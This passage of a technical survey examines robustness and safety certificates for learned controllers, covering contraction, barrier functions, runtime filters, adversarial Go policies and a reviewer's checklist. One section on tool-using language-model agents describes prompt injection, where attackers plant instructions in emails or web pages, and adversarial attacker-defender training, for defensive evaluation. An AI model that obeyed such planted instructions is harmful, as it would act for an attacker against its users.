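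Young and Pugeault also added random noise to every observation on six of the tasks. The penalty improved the reward on four of them but made little difference on Walker Stand and Cheetah Run. Walker Stand's exponent had fallen the most of any task, so a lower exponent does not reliably predict a higher reward under sensor noise. The penalty did keep the noisy Walker Stand trajectories closer together.

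Sensitivity can also make training harder. Young and Pugeault cite a theorem by Tao Wang, Sylvia Herbert and Sicun Gao, which guarantees that the return has a finite Lipschitz constant only if the exponent is below −ln γ, where γ is the discount factor. For γ = 0.99 this limit is 0.01, and every exponent in the table's first column exceeds it. Above the limit, a small update to the controller can change the return substantially, which makes it harder to reduce the sensitivity through training.

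### Limiting the policy's Lipschitz constant

Another remedy is to limit how sharply the controller's output can change with its input. Wu and colleagues rescale each layer's weights to a norm adjusted during training. They penalise the product of these norms only when it exceeds a chosen target, so the penalty does not affect how a network below the target fits its data. The same limit supports the return bound described earlier.

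This works when the controller causes the sensitivity. In the running example, a limit of 2 would have ruled out the spike that reversed the motion. A limit does little when the plant causes the sensitivity, as gravity does for the pendulum.

The limit also reduces accuracy. Wu and colleagues train their network to imitate an expert, and a network that must vary slowly cannot copy abrupt changes in the expert's actions. The possible loss of return is then the sum of the losses from imperfect imitation and sensor error. Wu and colleagues report little effect on performance in practice. Because the product of layer norms is such a loose bound, the penalty may also exclude networks that already vary slowly enough.

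On an unstable plant, limiting the controller's Lipschitz constant can make matters worse. Using u = −2 tanh(0.6x) in the running example reduces the constant from 2 to 1.2, but it also lowers the contraction rate at 0 from 1 to 0.2 and shrinks the region of attraction from |x| < 1.915 to |x| < 1.317. If the constant is below 1, the controller cannot return even small displacements to 0.

### Contraction layers and hardware tests

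A penalty can also target contraction directly. Zinage, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2026), in *ContractionPPO*, use PPO to train a controller for a four-legged robot, together with a second network that outputs a contraction metric M. If e is the difference between the actual and desired states, V = eᵀMe is its squared weighted length. At each state visited in simulation, the program computes

V̇/V + α + a margin,

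where V̇ is the rate of change of V and α is the required rate of decrease. It adds any positive result to the training loss. The metric network uses information that only the simulator provides, such as the robot's exact velocity, and the robot runs only the controller. Training took about two hours with 4,096 simulated robots in parallel.

In the hardware test, a Unitree Go1 robot had to hold a handstand on a moving platform without leaving a circle of radius 0.8 metres. It stayed inside, while robots running controllers trained with ordinary PPO and two other methods drifted out. It also stayed inside in wind-tunnel winds of 4.8 to 9.6 metres per second, although its training had not included wind.

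The published failure rates are inconsistent, though both sets rank the methods in the same order. The text gives averages of 10% for the new method, 38% for the next-best method and 89% for ordinary PPO, while a table covering 2,500 episodes gives 0%, 20% and 99%.

These tests are good evidence that the robot can withstand disturbances, but the accompanying proof of contraction is wrong. The proof must show that the largest eigenvalue of a matrix is negative. The required contraction rate α is added in that matrix, but the published bound subtracts it, so a larger α makes the condition easier to meet. Even the unstable loop dx/dt = x would pass with M = 1 and α = 3. With the sign corrected, the bound has no negative terms, so it can never prove contraction.

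The remaining condition is checked at sampled states. Zinage and colleagues also assume that trajectories never leave the region explored in training. The interval method that Harapanahalli and colleagues used for the quadrotor could in principle check the metric over that whole region. But the Go1 has 12 joints, and their angles and velocities alone would require checking about 17 million sign patterns for each part of the region.

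The metric may also require something the controller cannot do. It covers the robot's position, but Zinage and colleagues define the controller's input as the joint configuration. On a level floor, two robots standing 10 centimetres apart in the same posture would receive the same readings, make the same movements and stay 10 centimetres apart, so no metric can prove that this gap shrinks.

### The two vector fields in a flow-matching policy

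Many recent robot policies generate their actions by flow matching. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Ground Your Steps*, describe the procedure. The policy draws random noise and follows a learned vector field over an artificial time τ from 0 to 1. The robot then executes the endpoint as a short sequence of commands. In the simplest case, where the endpoint h(1) is the robot's velocity, there are two vector fields:

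dh/dτ = u(h, τ; x) generates the velocity while the robot's state x is held fixed,

dx/dt = h(1) moves the robot.

A robustness certificate concerns the field that moves the robot, which can be unstable even when the field that generates the policy's output is stable. Suppose the generating field is u = 10(x − h), where x is the robot's state and h is the velocity being generated. Generation shrinks differences in the initial noise by a factor of about 22,000, so for a given x the policy produces almost the same velocity every time. That velocity is approximately x, so dx/dt ≈ x and the robot diverges.

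Conversely, generation can have a sensitive field even when the robots converge. For example, if generation ends at −x plus three times the noise, it triples every difference in the noise, so its field is sensitive. Two robots that receive the same noise still approach each other at rate 1.

A sensitive generating field can still lead to poor actions. Yang and colleagues explain that small errors can grow sharply near τ = 1. They tested two large robot models, π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, on 50 simulated tasks. π0.5 succeeded most often with four integration steps and GR00T N1.7 with six, and success fell when either model used more. Placing fewer steps near the end raised average success from 67.5% to 70.3% for π0.5 and from 49.2% to 52.0% for GR00T N1.7. Better actions may help the robot, but the method doesn't provide a δ for its motion.

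The same caution applies to *Learning Robust Visuomotor Policies via Dynamics Alignment* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025). The paper proves, under stated assumptions, that a mismatch between a planned action and its predicted outcome contracts over the generation time τ, before the robot moves.

### Policies that are stable by construction

Pérez-Dattari, Leiva and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Dynamics Flow*, constrain the field that moves the robot. They define a Lyapunov function V(x) = |ψ(x) − ψ(x*)|², where ψ is a network and x* is the target. At each state, the velocities that reduce V fill one side of a plane, and the method steers generation to end on that side.

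For example, let V = |x|² and suppose the robot is at (1, 0) when an unconstrained policy generates the velocity (0.5, 1), which would take it further from the target at the origin. Changing the first component to −0.1 makes V decrease and leaves the sideways motion unchanged.

The soft version of the method penalises violations at sampled states during training. The hard version builds the correction into the network and requires ψ to be invertible, so that V is zero only at the target. In continuous time, the hard version guarantees convergence from every starting state.

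The table compares both versions with the same kind of policy trained without constraints. The handwriting task uses 30 two-dimensional motions, with 900 simulated trajectories per model. The high-dimensional task reproduces a simulated chemical reaction with 1,682 state variables.

| | Unconstrained | Soft | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwriting: trajectories that miss the target | 40% | 0% | 0% |
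| Handwriting: error in copying demonstrations | 2.14 | 2.40 | 2.66 |
| Chemical reaction: trajectories that miss the target | 100% | 2.3% | 0% |
| Velocities per second, two dimensions | 342 | 342 | 17 |
| Velocities per second, position and orientation | 148 | 148 | 13 |

The hard version gives the strongest guarantee but copies the demonstrations less accurately and runs far more slowly. Pérez-Dattari and colleagues consider 13 velocities per second enough for many manipulation tasks. A robot that must recover its balance would probably need a higher rate.

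The guarantee also depends on the time step. If the robot in the example follows the corrected velocity (−0.1, 1) for 0.3 units of time, it reaches (0.97, 0.3), and V rises from 1 to about 1.03. Pérez-Dattari and colleagues therefore derive a stricter condition for discrete steps, which confines the velocity to a ball. A few trajectories can still fail when ψ changes too sharply for the numerical integration. In one variant of the hard version, 0.044% of trajectories missed the target.

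Like other Lyapunov functions, V shows that trajectories converge to the target, but not that neighbouring trajectories stay close on the way. If the demonstrations pass an obstacle on both sides, the policy may send two nearly identical starting states along different routes, even though V decreases along both. So δ may be as small as before for starting states away from the target.

The method also assumes the robot can follow the velocities it receives. On a real humanoid, Pérez-Dattari and colleagues used the hard version to generate reference poses for inserting a cylinder into a container, and a separate controller tracked those poses at 500 updates per second. The motion converged from most starting poses, but self-collisions and the limits of the arm's reach caused a few failures. The stability proof covers only the reference motion, so a certificate for the arm itself would also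 need a bound on the tracking error, which acts as a continuing disturbance.

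## From a local certificate to the safety of a deployed agent

A controller can have a valid certificate and still fail. In the running example, dx/dt = x − 2 tanh(x), the gap between two trajectories grows at an exponential rate of at most 1, so over 3.9 units of time it grows by a factor of at most exp(3.9), or 49.4. This proves that δ = 0.001 is sufficient for ε = 0.05 at every starting state. Trajectories from 2.5 and 2.501 are only 0.048 apart after 3.9 units, but both have passed 26 and will never return to the target at 0.

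### Closeness and safety

A closeness certificate extends what an engineer knows about one trajectory to its neighbours. To conclude that the neighbours are safe, the engineer must also show that the undisturbed trajectory stays at least ε away from every unsafe state. Suppose states with |x| ≥ 1.6 are unsafe in the running example. The trajectory from 1.4 moves straight towards 0, so its clearance never falls below 0.2. For |x| up to 1.5, displacements below 0.02 cause deviations below 0.05 for all time, so every trajectory that starts within 0.02 of 1.4 is safe.

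Vats, Xia and Figueroa (2026), in *A Reachability-based Safety Certificate for Dynamical System Motion Policies*, use a function that captures this clearance. Let h(x) be the distance from x to the nearest unsafe state, counted as negative inside the unsafe set. Their value function is

V(x) = the smallest value of h along the whole future trajectory from x.

If V(x) is at least ε and the closeness certificate holds for all time, every start within δ of x is safe. A known rate of convergence makes it possible to compute V with a finite simulation. In the running example, a trajectory from 1.4 approaches the target, 0, at an exponential rate of at least 0.265, so it comes within 0.1 of the target in at most ln(14)/0.265, or about 10 units of time, and stays there. No unsafe state lies that close to the target, so simulating ten units is enough.

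A certificate can also be strongest where the controller is stuck. The spiked version of the neuron had a second stable equilibrium near 0.3026, and a state that settles there never reaches the target. States near this equilibrium approach each other at a rate of about 800, compared with 1 at the target. A contraction proof therefore succeeds easily between 0.3025 and 0.303, but it shows only that the agent will stay stuck under small disturbances.

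Reaching the goal doesn't imply safety either. In *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates*, Mandal, Amir and colleagues (2024) trained networks of several sizes to dock a simulated spacecraft under a speed limit that tightens as it approaches. In 4,000 trials per network, one network docked every time but obeyed the speed limit in only 5% of its trials. The smallest network always obeyed the limit but docked in only 10% of its trials.

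### Covering the state space

A certificate for one safe trajectory covers only the starting states within δ of that trajectory's start. With δ = 0.01 in the maximum norm, each certificate covers a cell with sides of 0.02, so a unit cube in n dimensions needs 50ⁿ cells. That is 2,500 cells for two state variables and about 4 × 10¹³ for eight. A computer that certified a million cells per second would need about 15 months for the eight-dimensional cube.

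The count is higher under the Euclidean norm because a ball of radius 0.01 no longer contains a cell with sides of 0.02. In eight dimensions, the sides must shrink to 0.007. This gives 1.6 × 10¹⁷ cells, and the same computer would need about 5,000 years.

A bound proved for the whole region avoids this count. For example, the contraction proof for the quadrotor gave a single δ for a region in ten dimensions. The proof required checking 2ⁿ sign patterns in each part of the region, which is only 256 for n = 8. Lyapunov functions also replace the cells with one inequality. Branch-and-bound divides the region only where its bounds are too loose, but in the worst case the number of divisions still grows exponentially with dimension.

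Sampling random trajectories avoids the exponential growth, but it gives a failure probability instead of a proof. A check during operation also avoids this growth, because it only has to cover the current state. Vats and colleagues' value function suits such a check if a program can simulate the motion faster than the robot performs it.

### Scores for a whole controller

Nasir and Zenati try to describe a controller's behaviour over its whole state space with three scores. One of them, Mean Boundary Repulsion (MBR), is the average finite-time Lyapunov exponent over all free cells next to an obstacle. They treat a high average as evidence that the agent has learned to avoid the obstacle, because ridges of high exponents separate regions with different behaviour.

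The exponent measures how far neighbouring states separate, but not the direction they move. In the running example, suppose states with |x| ≥ 2 are unsafe and the boundary cells are at ±1.95. The exponent at these cells lies between 0.84 and 1 at every horizon, so the MBR is high. Yet both states enter the unsafe set within about one unit of time, because they lie beyond the ridge at 1.915 that marks the edge of recovery.

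A safe controller can also have a low MBR. The replacement controller from the previous section moves every outer state inwards at the same speed, so neighbouring states stay the same distance apart until they come near the target. Its exponent at the boundary is therefore zero over a short horizon.

In Nasir and Zenati's own results, MBR did not change consistently with training. On a grid world with scattered blocks, it fell from 0.0845 before training to 0.0807 after 1,200 episodes. On two other grid worlds, it rose with training, from 0.0040 to 0.0994 and from 0.0101 to 0.0911. The published algorithm may contribute to this inconsistency. It computes final positions only for cells outside obstacles, but the exponent at a cell uses the final positions of its neighbours to the right and below. For many boundary cells, one of those neighbours is an obstacle, and the pseudocode does not define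 its final position.

The other two scores are meant to detect traps. To compute Aggregated Spurious Attractor Strength (ASAS), Nasir and Zenati run the agent from many random starts and count how many runs end in each cell. They find every local peak in these counts outside the goal, discard peaks below a chosen fraction of the highest count in the goal, and add up the rest. ASAS is this sum divided by the highest count in the goal. A value above 1 means, in their terms, that the traps dominate the goal.

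Some peaks are only places that agents were passing through when the run ended. To discount these, the third score, Temporally-Aware Spurious Attractor Strength (TASAS), multiplies each peak's count by the fraction of new runs started from that peak that fail to reach the goal. On a grid world with a U-shaped obstacle, ASAS was 1.23 after training but TASAS was 0.07, because most of the apparent traps were on the way to the goal.

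A score of zero does not rule out traps. Suppose 80% of runs end in one goal cell and 5% in a trap. If the score excludes peaks below a tenth of the goal's count, it is zero despite the trap. A high score can also exaggerate a minor trap. If 60% of runs end in the goal, spread evenly over 20 cells, each goal cell has 3%. A trap cell with 6% then gives a score of 2, although ten times as many runs reached the goal.

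These scores are most useful for finding faults. For a published lunar lander controller, ASAS and TASAS were equal, at 3.9038, which means that no restart from any counted peak reached the landing pad. A failed run is a counterexample, so this is good evidence that the controller fails to reach the pad from some starts. Nasir and Zenati call the policy "demonstrably unsafe", which is a stronger claim than the scores support, because a lander that circles or hovers has not necessarily crashed.

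A low score for this lander would have meant much less, because the analysis covered only the two-dimensional slice described earlier, in which the lander always starts upright and at rest. A lander that recovers from all of these starts might still crash when it arrives tilted or falling fast.

### Perception

The certificates so far measure δ as a displacement of the state, in metres or radians, but many controllers receive camera images. A change in lighting can alter every pixel without moving the vehicle, so these certificates do not cover it. They may not even cover a displacement within δ if the vision system estimates the state incorrectly from the new image.

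Sun, Musavi and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Certifiably Robust Controllers Using Fragile Perception*, point out that errors in machine vision can be strongly biased and depend on the state. Their perception function takes the true state and returns the perceived one. If it returns the same reading for two different states, a controller that uses only that reading can't respond to them differently. In the running example, suppose a camera reports x = 0 whenever |x| is below 0.1. The neuron's output is then zero, so a state at 0.05 drifts outwards until it reaches 0.1. With exact readings, the state would return to 0.

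The method learns from sampled pairs of true and perceived states. For each reading, it computes an ellipsoid that contains the true state with high probability. It then trains a controller and a safety certificate to tolerate this uncertainty. If the ellipsoids are too large, it collects more samples. If very different states keep producing the same reading, the method may not find a safe controller, but it reports which readings cause the problem.

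The tests included lane keeping with simulated camera images. The guarantee depends on the statistical model behind the ellipsoids and on the conditions under which the samples were collected. The perception function depends only on the vehicle's state, so fog that was absent from the samples would change the function itself. A reviewer should ask for samples from each kind of weather and lighting the vehicle will operate in.

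### A plant that differs from the model

One way to handle model error of known size is to treat it as a disturbance. Another is to prove the certificate for a range of models. *Safe Nonlinear Control Using Robust Neural Lyapunov-Barrier Functions* (Dawson, Qin and colleagues, 2021) requires one certificate to work at several extreme settings of the plant's parameters, such as its mass or friction. When the dynamics are linear in the parameters, a control action that satisfies the certificate's condition at all the extremes also satisfies it for every combination in between.

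Suppose the drift in the running example is ax, where a lies between 1 and 1.2. The Lyapunov function V = x² changes at rate 2x(ax − 2 tanh(x)), which is linear in a, so if the rate is negative at both ends of the range, it is negative throughout. Requiring it to be negative at a = 1.2 reduces the certified region of attraction from |x| < 1.915 to |x| < 1.51. A steeper drift would reduce the region further, so the certificate depends on the stated range being correct.

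Dawson and colleagues tested their controllers with parameters drawn at random from the permitted range. Every run stayed safe on four tasks, but only 83% did on a two-dimensional quadrotor task. Robust model predictive control kept at most 53% of runs safe on that task, but it had to use a linear approximation of the quadrotor and treat the parameter errors as an added disturbance. The quadrotor result is a reason not to treat a trained certificate as a proved one. Training enforced the conditions only at sampled states, and the program that chooses each action could relax them when it found no action that satisfied them. Dawson and colleagues acknowledge that good test results do not replace rigorous verification.

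### Other agents that react

A closed loop must include everything that affects its next state. If a pedestrian reacts to a car, a certificate for the car alone is incomplete. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) studies what happens when a car changes its plan in response to a safety guarantee and the pedestrian then responds to the new plan.

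A common approach is to record many pedestrian paths, measure how far each deviates from its predicted path, and choose a radius that covers 90% of the deviations. The car then keeps that distance, plus a safety margin, from the predicted path. The next path falls within the radius with about 90% probability if it comes from the same distribution as the recorded ones. But if the car drives more aggressively, pedestrians may behave differently, and the old recordings would no longer represent them.

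In a simulated crossing, a radius of about 0.54 was based on recordings that did not reflect the car's new behaviour. Almost no pedestrian path stayed within it, so the 90% guarantee no longer held. A path outside the radius does not always lead to a collision, because the car also keeps a safety margin. The new method produced a radius of about 0.78 and kept the intended coverage.

The method limits how much the guarantee can change when the car updates its plan. If q is the radius that covers 90% of paths under the current plan, the radius for the next plan must be at least

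q + β × (largest change in the car's control inputs),

where β limits how strongly the pedestrian responds. A simpler version replaces the second term with κ times the change in radius. In a test with quadcopters, the first radius was 8 metres, q was about 1.31 metres and κ was 0.6. The next radius was (1.31 + 0.6 × 8)/1.6, or 3.82 metres. Moving directly to 1.31 metres would have ignored the other quadcopters' response to the new plan.

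In that test, even the methods that ignored interaction had no collisions. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues explain that all the quadcopters had trained together to avoid one another, so a change of plan had little effect on their behaviour. The result gives little evidence about encounters with drones from another manufacturer. Their convergence theorem requires κ below one third, so it does not cover this test, although the radius did settle near 1 metre.

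The guarantee depends on a limit on how strongly the other agents react. Such a limit is hard to establish for pedestrians, and an adversary would have reason to exceed it.

### Opponents that learn

An opponent that trains against a controller can look for situations that ordinary operation rarely produces. The board game Go is a good test because the rules limit what an opponent can do, and the best programs play far better than any human. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) showed that such an opponent could defeat KataGo, a leading open-source program. The opponent leads KataGo to form a ring of stones and then captures the ring. The attack still worked when KataGo examined up to ten million positions per move, and one of the paper's authors learned to repeat it without a computer.

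KataGo's developers added examples of the attack to its training. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested the resulting networks and trained their own defended version over nine rounds, each time training the program against the latest attacker and then the attacker against the improved program. The table shows how often new attackers beat these defences.

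| Defended program | New attack | Positions examined per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | KataGo gives away two stones | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | ring of stones | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | ring of stones | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training | ring of stones, ninth attacker | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of training | ring of stones, separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |

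The separately trained attacker used less than 5% of the computing power used to train the program it beat. The program had learned to defeat the earlier attackers, but it was still vulnerable to a variation of the attack that a human would find easy to handle. Replacing KataGo's type of network with a vision transformer, an architecture first developed for images, did not remove the weakness. *Adversarial policies in Go*, a project page from the research group FAR.AI, reports that the attack also works against several other Go programs.

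A local certificate would not have prevented these losses. The attacker makes only legal moves, so it never displaces the state in the way the certificate covers. It is also unclear how to measure distance between board positions, since one stone can decide a game. Tseng and colleagues instead ask whether a program makes mistakes that a human would avoid, how much computing power an attacker needs, and whether the program can overcome a weakness by thinking longer.

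If an opponent's influence is strictly limited, a proof can also cover opponents that learn. In the running example, the tube bound holds for every push up to 0.1, no matter how the opponent chooses it. Strategy matters only if the opponent can exceed that limit or affect the loop in another way. A limit on pedestrians' walking speed would give a similar guarantee for a car, but the car might have to stop whenever anyone was nearby.

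### Agents that use software

Distance is harder to define for a language model that acts through software tools. Its state includes the conversation, the files it can change and any remote services it uses, and researchers have no agreed norm for such a state. The number of changed characters is a poor measure of effect, because one extra space in a deletion command can make it delete an entire disk instead of one folder, while rewording a whole instruction may have no effect.

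Even with a suitable norm, a certificate would need a model of how every tool responds. It would also need a way to handle random outputs, since two runs from the same state can differ. Without these, no one can compute a flow map or a useful δ.

Developers therefore rely on tests. One common threat is prompt injection, in which an attacker places instructions in text that the agent reads, such as an email or a web page. *GPT-Red* (2026) trains an attacking model and a defending model against each other. On tests kept separate from training, defenders became more robust at a roughly steady rate, and those that faced trained attackers improved fastest. The paper also tests whether attacks found against one model work against eight others.

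This evidence is useful, but it covers only particular attackers. The nine rounds of Go training followed a similar scheme and produced a program that beat all but the last of its training opponents. A new attacker still defeated it. A fair test of a software agent should therefore include attackers trained from scratch after its developers have finished the defence.

Random testing has the same limit, because an attacker does not draw prompts from the test distribution and can repeat a successful prompt as often as the system allows.

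### Barriers, filters and fallback controllers

When the state and its dynamics are known well enough, a barrier certificate can prove safety directly, without comparing neighbouring trajectories. It uses a function h that is positive inside a safe set and zero at its edge, and requires

dh/dt ≥ −αh, with α > 0.

The closer h gets to zero, the more slowly it can fall, so it never becomes negative. In the running example, h = 1.9² − x² increases along every trajectory with 0 < |x| ≤ 1.9. A trajectory that starts in this interval therefore never leaves it, and the proof does not need an ε or a δ.

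Mandal and colleagues also prove that the spacecraft reaches its goal, using the kind of combined Lyapunov and barrier function described earlier. Their function has to fall by only 10⁻⁷ at each step until the spacecraft docks, so the proof gives no useful upper limit on how long docking takes.

A single certificate covered starting positions up to 3 metres away along each axis, but training for larger regions did not finish within 12 hours. Mandal and colleagues then trained a sequence of controllers, each of which only has to bring the spacecraft into the region certified for the next. Five controllers covered starting positions up to 11 metres away. This took 5.7 hours of computing, counting only the fastest of five attempts at each stage. The proof applies to a linear approximation of orbital motion and a thruster model with fixed limits.

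A runtime filter corrects a controller's actions during operation. It makes the smallest change that satisfies the barrier condition, so it leaves actions that already satisfy the condition unchanged. With some barriers, the filter keeps the state safe but traps it near the unsafe set. Suppose states with x ≥ 3 are unsafe in the running example, and a filter uses h = 3 − x with α = 1. If the state starts at x = 2.5, the filter slows it more and more as it approaches 3, so it never reaches 3 but also never returns to 0.

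The motor must also be strong enough to apply the filter's correction. When the state is at 3, the filter must add a push of 1.01 to the neuron's push of almost 2. If the motor cannot push harder than 2, the state passes 3 despite the filter.

The filter acts so late because h depends only on the current distance. Vats and colleagues' value function V depends on the whole future trajectory. Under the neuron alone, every trajectory that starts above 1.915 eventually passes 3, so the safe set ends at 1.915. A filter based on this smaller set can act while an extra push still works. At 1.95, a push of 0.03 is enough to stop the outward motion.

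For motion policies that always converge to one target, Vats and colleagues prove that the states with V ≥ 0 form the largest set from which the uncorrected policy stays safe. The smallest clearance over the rest of a trajectory stays constant until the robot passes the nearest obstacle, after which the clearance rises. The filter therefore does not interfere when the robot would pass an obstacle safely, even at close range. Vats and colleagues tested the filter on five kinds of policy and on a robot arm. For complex policies, a trained network approximates V, and the safety proof applies only if someone also bounds the network's error.

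Adding a filter changes the closed loop, so closeness certificates computed without it no longer apply. The filtered paths may all be safe but still diverge at an obstacle.

A fallback controller takes over completely when the main controller can no longer guarantee safety. It must start while the state is still inside the fallback's own certified region. In the running example, a controller that pushes inwards with full force can recover from any state with |x| < 2 if the motor's limit is 2. Under a steady outward push of 0.1, the recoverable region shrinks to |x| < 1.9.

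The switch must therefore happen before the state reaches 1.9. Suppose a monitor reads the state every 0.1 units of time with an error of up to 0.02. Near 1.9, the same push can move the state outwards by about 0.01 between readings. The monitor should switch when the reading reaches 1.87, so that the true state is still below 1.9. A fallback with a large certified region helps little if the monitor detects the problem too late, or if both controllers depend on the same faulty sensor.

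### A reviewer's checklist

A reviewer who receives a local robustness certificate as part of a safety case can work through the following points.

1. Write down the region, norm, horizon, kind of perturbation, model, δ and ε. If one is missing, ask for it before looking at the results.
2. Find out whether the bound covers every state in the region or is the largest value found among samples. For a proof, ask which tolerances the verifier used and which states it skipped.
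3. Compare δ with disturbances measured on the real system, in the same norm and units. A δ of 3 × 10⁻⁸ is of no use if the sensor is accurate only to 10⁻³.
4. Ask for separate evidence that the undisturbed trajectories keep a clearance of at least ε and reach the intended goal.
5. Estimate how many of the expected starting states lie in the certified region. Ask what the agent does in the others.
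6. Check whether sensor bias, wind or model errors can continue throughout a run. If they can, ask for a bound that covers continuing disturbances.
7. For a camera or another complex sensor, ask in which conditions the developers collected their data. Look for pairs of different states that produce the same reading.
8. Identify every other agent that can affect the system, and check what the proof assumes about its reactions. If it could be hostile, have an independent team train new attackers against the finished system.
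9. Confirm that any filter has enough force to make its corrections and does not create new traps. For a fallback controller, check the switching point against sensor errors and delays.
10. Check that the deployed weights, numerical precision and time step match the verified ones. Any later change to them requires a new proof or a bound on the difference.
11. Ask how operators will notice when an assumption fails, and what the agent will do then.
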